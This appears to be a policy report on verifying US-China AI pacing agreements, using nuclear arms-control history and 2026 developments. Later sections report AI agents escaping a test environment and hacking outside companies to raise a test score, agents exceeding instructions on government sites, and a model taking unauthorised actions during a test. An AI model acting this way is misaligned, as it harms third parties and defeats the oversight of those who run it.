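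Baker's closest parallel for AI is the tracking of uranium and plutonium. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors check the accounts, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. For AI, chips would replace the nuclear material. An earlier version of the IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Baker therefore recommended starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could quickly extend. He also recommended ways of inspecting chips without exposing what is on them.

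Baker concluded that such preparations would reduce each foreseeable difficulty to a level that at least one successful nuclear system had faced. But different systems faced different difficulties. The missile treaties protected military secrets at a limited number of bases, while the IAEA inspected civilian industry in many countries. An AI agreement might have to do both in the same buildings.

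Two later reports turned the idea into a list of engineering problems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is and follows the rules, and they must rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. The report describes six largely independent ways to do this:

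- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Cheaters could probably get around the first three until engineers solve open problems. The other three need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about starting early, because they thought access could often substitute for technology. Inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the technical methods needed years of development. They also preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a large training run might be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, while only a few companies make the chips.

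*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the fullest version of this substitution. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The companies already log most of this for their own purposes. The inspectors would have access to nearly everything but could not change any of it. Choussat and Khoja think these inspections could enforce even detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

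Choussat and Khoja cite the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors did not read the weapons laboratories' internal mail. A closer nuclear equivalent would be a Soviet physicist working inside the Livermore weapons laboratory. Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies' secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, researchers publish, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. That may be true, but a government that believes its lead depends on those secrets is unlikely to hand over the rest because a rival has stolen some.

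When *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors. The reply was that states could respond to a refusal as they do to one at a uranium enrichment plant, with pressure and, as a last resort, an attack. That might deter some refusals, but it relies on threats, whereas the Soviet Union opened Semipalatinsk to American seismologists without any such threat.

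### Those who doubt it

Daley thinks nuclear history can teach useful methods but doubts that an AI race gives states the same reason for restraint. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A state that expects a lasting monopoly from AI has no such reason to hold back. He therefore examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing without limiting either.

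Even here, he argues, better monitoring can make spying easier. Inspectors could use AI to find a hidden training run in a mass of records, but the same analysis might reveal a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply. They could also keep the records and reanalyse them later with more capable systems. The inspected state would then hand over less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, increasing the fear of spying.

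In the invented example used earlier for Coe and Vaynman's model, the watched state could safely allow at most a 40 percent chance of detection. If better analysis doubled what the watcher could gain from the same records, that limit would fall to 20 percent.

Daley's remedy is to design the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nuclear engineers did something similar for narrow measurements, such as the scans of closed missile canisters under the 1987 treaty. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI against a determined government.

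Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to apply arms control, which counts weapons and caps their number, to a general-purpose technology. They argue that an inspector would find nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it.

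Dodge and Hochberg's example is a good argument against verifying how people use a model. It is a weaker argument against a limit on training, which would apply to chips and computing operations regardless of the finished model's purpose. They also want strict export controls on chips, which require tracking where the chips go. Their objection still partly holds, because an export control only needs to establish who has the chips, while a training limit also depends on what the owner does with them.

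Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She cites other critics who raise similar differences, stressing that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that private developers build most of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

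Some nuclear lessons do not depend on the technology. A state that is behind has much the same reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it behind, whether the agreement covers nuclear work or AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and in one reading that Hatz reports, it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject an agreement on pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, if it would leave China permanently in second place.

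### When power or aims change

Patell and Guest look beyond a training halt and ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They identify two problems that could weaken almost any signal it sent in advance.

One difficulty, called the power-shift problem, is that a signal sent today may reveal little about what a state will do once it is far stronger. If AI made a country much richer, a deposit that looks enormous now might be trivial to it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it for breaking its word.

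The problem is especially serious for sunk costs, which are convincing only if unrestrained states are less willing than restrained ones to bear them. An unrestrained state close to gaining overwhelming power badly wants to avoid being attacked first, so it would be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. If 60 percent of each kind of state would make it, a receiver that initially saw a 20 percent chance that the state was restrained would still see a 20 percent chance after observing the sacrifice.

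The type-shift problem is that the sender's aims may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the old ones. Suppose a receiver is 60 percent sure that its rival is restrained, and thinks a restrained rival has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming unrestrained for good. The receiver's confidence that its rival is still restrained falls to 49 percent after two years and 35 percent after five, even if the rival signaled honestly at the start.

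Patell and Guest think a deposit could help if it were large enough and lasted. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and it would lose them if it broke its promise. They acknowledge that governments are very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. They also doubt that the problem will arise in its hardest form, because a rival that is unsure whether AI can give anyone overwhelming power, or thinks it could catch up, may need only modest reassurance.

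A halt in training would postpone the power shift for as long as both sides kept to it. The danger would come when the halt ended, particularly if one side had used it to prepare, as the Soviet Union did before resuming nuclear testing in 1961.

The power-shift problem hardly arose in the Soviet moratorium of 1985–87. Each superpower could already destroy the other, and no likely series of tests would have changed that. Reagan's planned missile defence came closest to posing the problem, since a working shield might have freed the United States from the threat of retaliation, but Soviet scientists thought they could defeat it cheaply. The situation in 1955 was closer to what Patell and Guest fear. The United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev apparently feared a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders could still expect to catch up, and by the early 1970s they largely had. A state that fell behind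 in AI might not be able to expect that, if being ahead helps a rival improve its systems faster.

Governments often changed their aims during the Cold War, as when Reagan ruled out the complete test ban that Carter had wanted. Agreements that involved physical destruction survived such changes best. After the two sides destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, a new leader who wanted them back would have had to build new ones. AI developers cannot offer quite the same assurance, because deleting a model does not prove that nobody kept a copy. They could destroy chips, but chips are expensive and have many other uses.

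### A monitoring station for one data centre

The Semipalatinsk stations monitored one known site for one kind of event. An AI equivalent might monitor a single declared data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, to show that nobody there was training a model with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^25. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the whole site could reach that limit in 29 days.

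Inspectors would have to count the chips, seal them in place and then account for their time. They could do this by showing that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run:

u < L ÷ (N × r × T)

Here u is the unexplained share of chip time, L is the limit in operations, N is the number of chips, r is the operations each chip performs per second, and T is the period in seconds. The site could perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations in a year, so inspectors could leave just under 8 percent of its chip time unexplained. If the owner could spread one run over ten such sites, the allowance at each would fall to about 0.8 percent, which would require much more precise monitoring.

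Power meters could show roughly how hard the chips were working. The host could also log what the chips were computing, and inspectors could check the log by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the work on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If 8 percent of the log were false, checking 50 pieces would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one false entry. If only 0.8 percent were false, 50 checks would have a 33 percent chance, and it would take about 400 to reach 96 percent. These figures assume that repeating a false entry always exposes it. It might not, because a cheater could design code and data to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

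Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive method. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when training a big model together. This is the closest equivalent to a distant seismometer, because inspectors would need to examine only the wiring, not the code. It would also stop the owner from using the site for permitted large training runs.

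Private engineers have begun building some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies stand to benefit if the idea succeeds, so the published failures may be the most useful part of the work.

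A crew from both countries would be the natural choice to run such a station, as it was in Kazakhstan. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. Each side would have to examine the devices, since a Chinese host would have little reason to trust monitoring features built into American chips. The arrangement would also need more permissions than the one at Semipalatinsk. The data centre's owner would have to agree, and its customers would want protection for their data. Either government could still block the visitors or their equipment.

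Even a perfect station would show only that no forbidden run took place at this data centre while the instruments were working. The host could switch them off, as Soviet officials did before nuclear tests. The station would also miss runs on chips hidden elsewhere, much as the seismologists could have missed a muffled explosion far from Kazakhstan.

The station would also miss progress that does not require a large run. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given ability each year, a run at the legal limit would achieve what had taken eight times as many operations three years earlier. Developers can make some models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer a question, which would look like permitted inference.

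Inspectors and whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. Scher's 28 suggested methods include resident inspectors, like those the US nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Such programmes could work fairly well while frontier research depends on perhaps tens of thousands of specialists, any of whom might talk. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time governments sign an agreement, so a secret project would need fewer people who could report it.

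## How rivals have answered openness and restraint in AI

As far as is publicly known, no AI developer has let a competitor inspect its training runs, and neither the United States nor China has opened a data centre to the other. But during 2026 developers stopped some training, published some information about themselves and proposed limits for the whole industry. The two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents.

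| 2026 | What one side did | What it gave up | Who could check | How rivals answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training after security incidents | Two weeks at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | Mainly the companies themselves | No clear answer from developers without such incidents |
| July | Over 1,300 AI company employees asked Washington to prepare for an international slowdown | Very little | Nothing to check yet | Two employers endorsed the request, but Washington ruled out a pause |
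| September–October | Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, then admitted them | Some secrecy | The evaluators, but not rivals | Matching step by OpenAI |
| September | The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents | Very little | Nobody, since each government decides what to report | China agreed to a channel without verification |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | People inside Anthropic | Silence so far |
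| 30 November | OpenAI proposed agreed limits on capability | Nothing until others agree | Nobody yet | Anthropic published its own figures but criticised the measure |

### Training halts after the July hacks

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI described a two-week halt to some of its training.

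Anthropic then disclosed that it had also paused some AI training for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

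Each company halted because of its own accident, although the order of the announcements makes Anthropic look as if it was matching the other company. Rivals could learn little about either company's restraint from its halt, because a careless developer would also have had to stop after hacking someone.

Both halts resembled Gorbachev's moratorium in that each company could end its halt at will. But American seismologists could confirm from abroad that Soviet tests had stopped, while OpenAI's competitors had no comparable way to see which training runs had stopped. Both companies asked METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, to review the incidents. A review of what went wrong is useful, but it doesn't establish how much training the company gave up.

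Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI halted training again on 25 September, after reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI alone would judge when it had met that condition.

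Unlike Gorbachev, who had asked the United States to join him, OpenAI asked nothing of its competitors, so they had no offer to accept or refuse. Google, xAI and the Chinese developers appear to have announced no comparable halts, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July. Their silence is poor evidence of how they would answer a real invitation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told *Fortune* that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

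### The employees' letter

In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not ask for an immediate halt. According to Axios, they wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

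Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Like Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, the endorsements required nothing until others acted too. They could still be sincere, since a company that fears its own technology may want a slowdown that binds everyone.

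Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training halts, but Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to stop. The letter may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its halt, because both companies had by then publicly supported pacing.

Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, though Nolan mentions corporate endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those open to managing the pace of AI, but his opinion does not commit Google to anything. There is too little evidence to classify xAI.

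IFP also found "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed a conditional version. Governments would identify which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research or to new uses of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, such a rule might attract support mainly because it would allow most of the work to continue.

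### Outside evaluators and a six-week delay

Amodei published an essay on 12 September proposing that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors, and in October its *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had such access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups.

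This is the clearest matching step between the companies, though the cause is uncertain. OpenAI had its own incidents to answer for, and the White House had called for embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Unlike in the nuclear cases, neither company inspects the other. A third party, METR, works inside both, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many countries. If both companies trusted METR, it could confirm that each was keeping to a limit without passing on trade secrets, but their current arrangements do not give it that job.

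Amodei calls his explanation of why competitors copy such steps the "Race to the Top". When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Osgood expected a first step to draw a response by reducing the rival's fear, whereas Amodei relies on the rival's fear of losing staff and customers. This could work between companies in one labour market, but it is hard to see how it would influence the Chinese government. Amodei also has a stake in the theory because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models.

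In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of restraint than the halts that followed the July hacks.

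Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining may be a substantial sacrifice. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese competitor. Anthropic may lose less, because its staff can go on improving existing models and preparing the next run.

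Competitors had no independent way to know when Anthropic had planned to begin. A company that was waiting for chips or fixing a technical problem could also call its delay voluntary. Evaluators inside Anthropic could settle whether the delay was voluntary if they had seen the plans and were free to publish what they found. For now, rivals must largely trust that Anthropic made a sacrifice, and none appears to have matched it. Only days have passed, so they may still respond.

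### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on the limits and show that adequate safeguards were in place before each step up. A week earlier, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common measure.

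Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Developers use word fragments instead of words, but the idea is the same. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because different companies could run the same test on the same text and compare a single number.

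Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer near the limit could submit a version deliberately made slightly worse at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

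Like the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a perplexity limit might restrain only the activity that is easiest to measure while the rest continued.

OpenAI's proposal was closer to Open Skies than to the Semipalatinsk stations, because it would restrain nobody until others agreed. Anthropic's figures were a small one-sided transparency offer, since they gave competitors information without asking for the same in return. But Anthropic measured its own models, so the figures have the same weakness as any self-declaration.

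The exchange also resembles the argument over CORRTEX, in which each government preferred the method that suited its own aims. After only a few days, it is impossible to tell whether similar interests lie behind the disagreement over perplexity. Kaplan's technical objections are strong, and he offered to collaborate rather than simply refusing. The two companies would show their intent more clearly by letting an evaluator they both trust run an agreed set of tests on their unreleased models.

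### Washington's refusal and Beijing's condition

On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as the Center for American Progress reports. Later that month Trump gave a different reason, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

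If Bessent gave the real reason, evidence that China was willing to slow down could change the American answer. If Trump did, Washington would not welcome even an honest Chinese halt, because it would not make up for the lead that Washington thought it was giving away. Trump's position resembles Reagan's in a 1982 directive, which opposed a test ban even if the Soviet Union complied. Trump's officials may disagree among themselves, as Reagan's did.

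On the day Bessent spoke, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the charge groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The accusation somewhat weakens Bessent's argument, because if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. A slowdown would still give them time to catch up.

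Around the beginning of September, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a commentary that set two conditions for talks. Both sides should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules would apply to its own companies. The commentary said the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models. Analysts widely read the commentary as a signal of Beijing's official position, but a broadcaster's post is weaker evidence of that position than a government statement.

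The demand for audits sounds like a way to avoid talks, since Beijing could always ask for another audit. The Center for American Progress is more hopeful, arguing that the United States has already done much of what the commentary asked. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Trump administration had also kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and gotten OpenAI to limit the release of another model.

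Much of this restraint did little to reassure China, because the administration kept the rules secret. Publishing them would be an easy one-sided transparency offer. Chinese officials could check the rules against American companies' model release dates, though not against how the companies used models internally. American lawmakers and campaigners already want the rules published for their own reasons. Beijing wants the other side to restrain itself first, much as Soviet leaders in 1955 wanted arms cuts before they would accept inspection.

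### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents and hold a dialogue on AI by November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

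The nearest precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. As Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University pointed out about the American proposal, each government can accept such a channel without trusting the other. But a hotline only carries what a government chooses to send. A state whose model had escaped would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, quite possibly before it understood what had happened. The United States and China also have a patchy record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

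On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

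Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum safety measures, but gave too little detail for anyone to judge compliance. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

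The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is worthwhile, but neither side can easily check it. An officer who approves every computer recommendation within seconds is involved in some sense, and a rival could not tell that officer from a careful one by satellite. In this respect the promise is closer to the biological weapons pledges of the early 1970s than to a limit on missiles.

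Washington had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China just before the meeting. Osgood warned that threats and friendly gestures undermine each other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new controls to test the improvement in relations. Many Americans who favour pacing also favour the controls. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety alongside firm export controls, and IFP recommends preparing joint verification while extending the American lead. One reason is that a larger lead would give American companies more time to slow down safely. But Beijing may see the combination much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as an agreement that would keep it permanently behind.

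The two governments have agreed to talk and to report accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on its AI development that the other could check. In terms of the four outcomes used for the nuclear cases, they have moved beyond refusal and silence but have not reached agreed verification.

### Showing Beijing what went wrong

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that a "huge way" to influence China would be to show honestly what Americans were observing and what they were doing about it. She considered the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress proposed doing this through a technical briefing on the attack at which Chinese officials could ask questions.

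Of all the ideas discussed in 2026, briefing Chinese officials on the hack comes closest to a one-sided transparency offer between the governments. The Semipalatinsk stations gave Americans evidence about Soviet conduct, whereas the briefing would give Chinese officials evidence about the technology. That evidence might persuade them that a slowdown was in China's own interest. In terms of the earlier inequality, the briefing would raise China's expected gain from mutual restraint without requiring China to trust Washington more.

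The Chernobyl disaster may have helped Gorbachev in a similar way. An admission of failure is also more convincing than a boast, because governments seldom invent embarrassing accidents. Chinese officials might still suspect Washington of exaggerating the danger to persuade them to slow down. Letting Chinese specialists examine the technical records would help reduce that suspicion.

Those records could also be useful to attackers. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, points out that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He recommends sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability, or keeping the discussion general where the details are too risky. He thinks binding agreements are probably unachievable for now, but that each side will assume the worst if it knows nothing about the other's safeguards.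 Officials can at least learn from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is weaker than verification, because people who fully understand a danger may still accept it.

The Center for American Progress argues that Washington should consider publishing research on controlling AI even if China does not reciprocate. Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer, which would benefit Americans too. This makes a first step much easier than usual, because the United States would gain something even if China used the research and gave nothing back. The argument holds only for research that does little to make models more capable.

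Scholars from China and Western countries have meanwhile started working on verification. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their joint paper on verifying frontier AI. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check. For example, "humans will remain in control" is too vague to verify, but "this site trained no model above a stated size" could be tested in principle. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others.

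This resembles the scientists' meetings that led to the NRDC agreement of 1986, except that the seismologists' methods were ready to use, while Shih and colleagues think theirs need further testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Velikhov also had influence with Gorbachev. There is no public evidence yet that the Chinese authors have comparable influence with Xi, or their Western colleagues with Trump.
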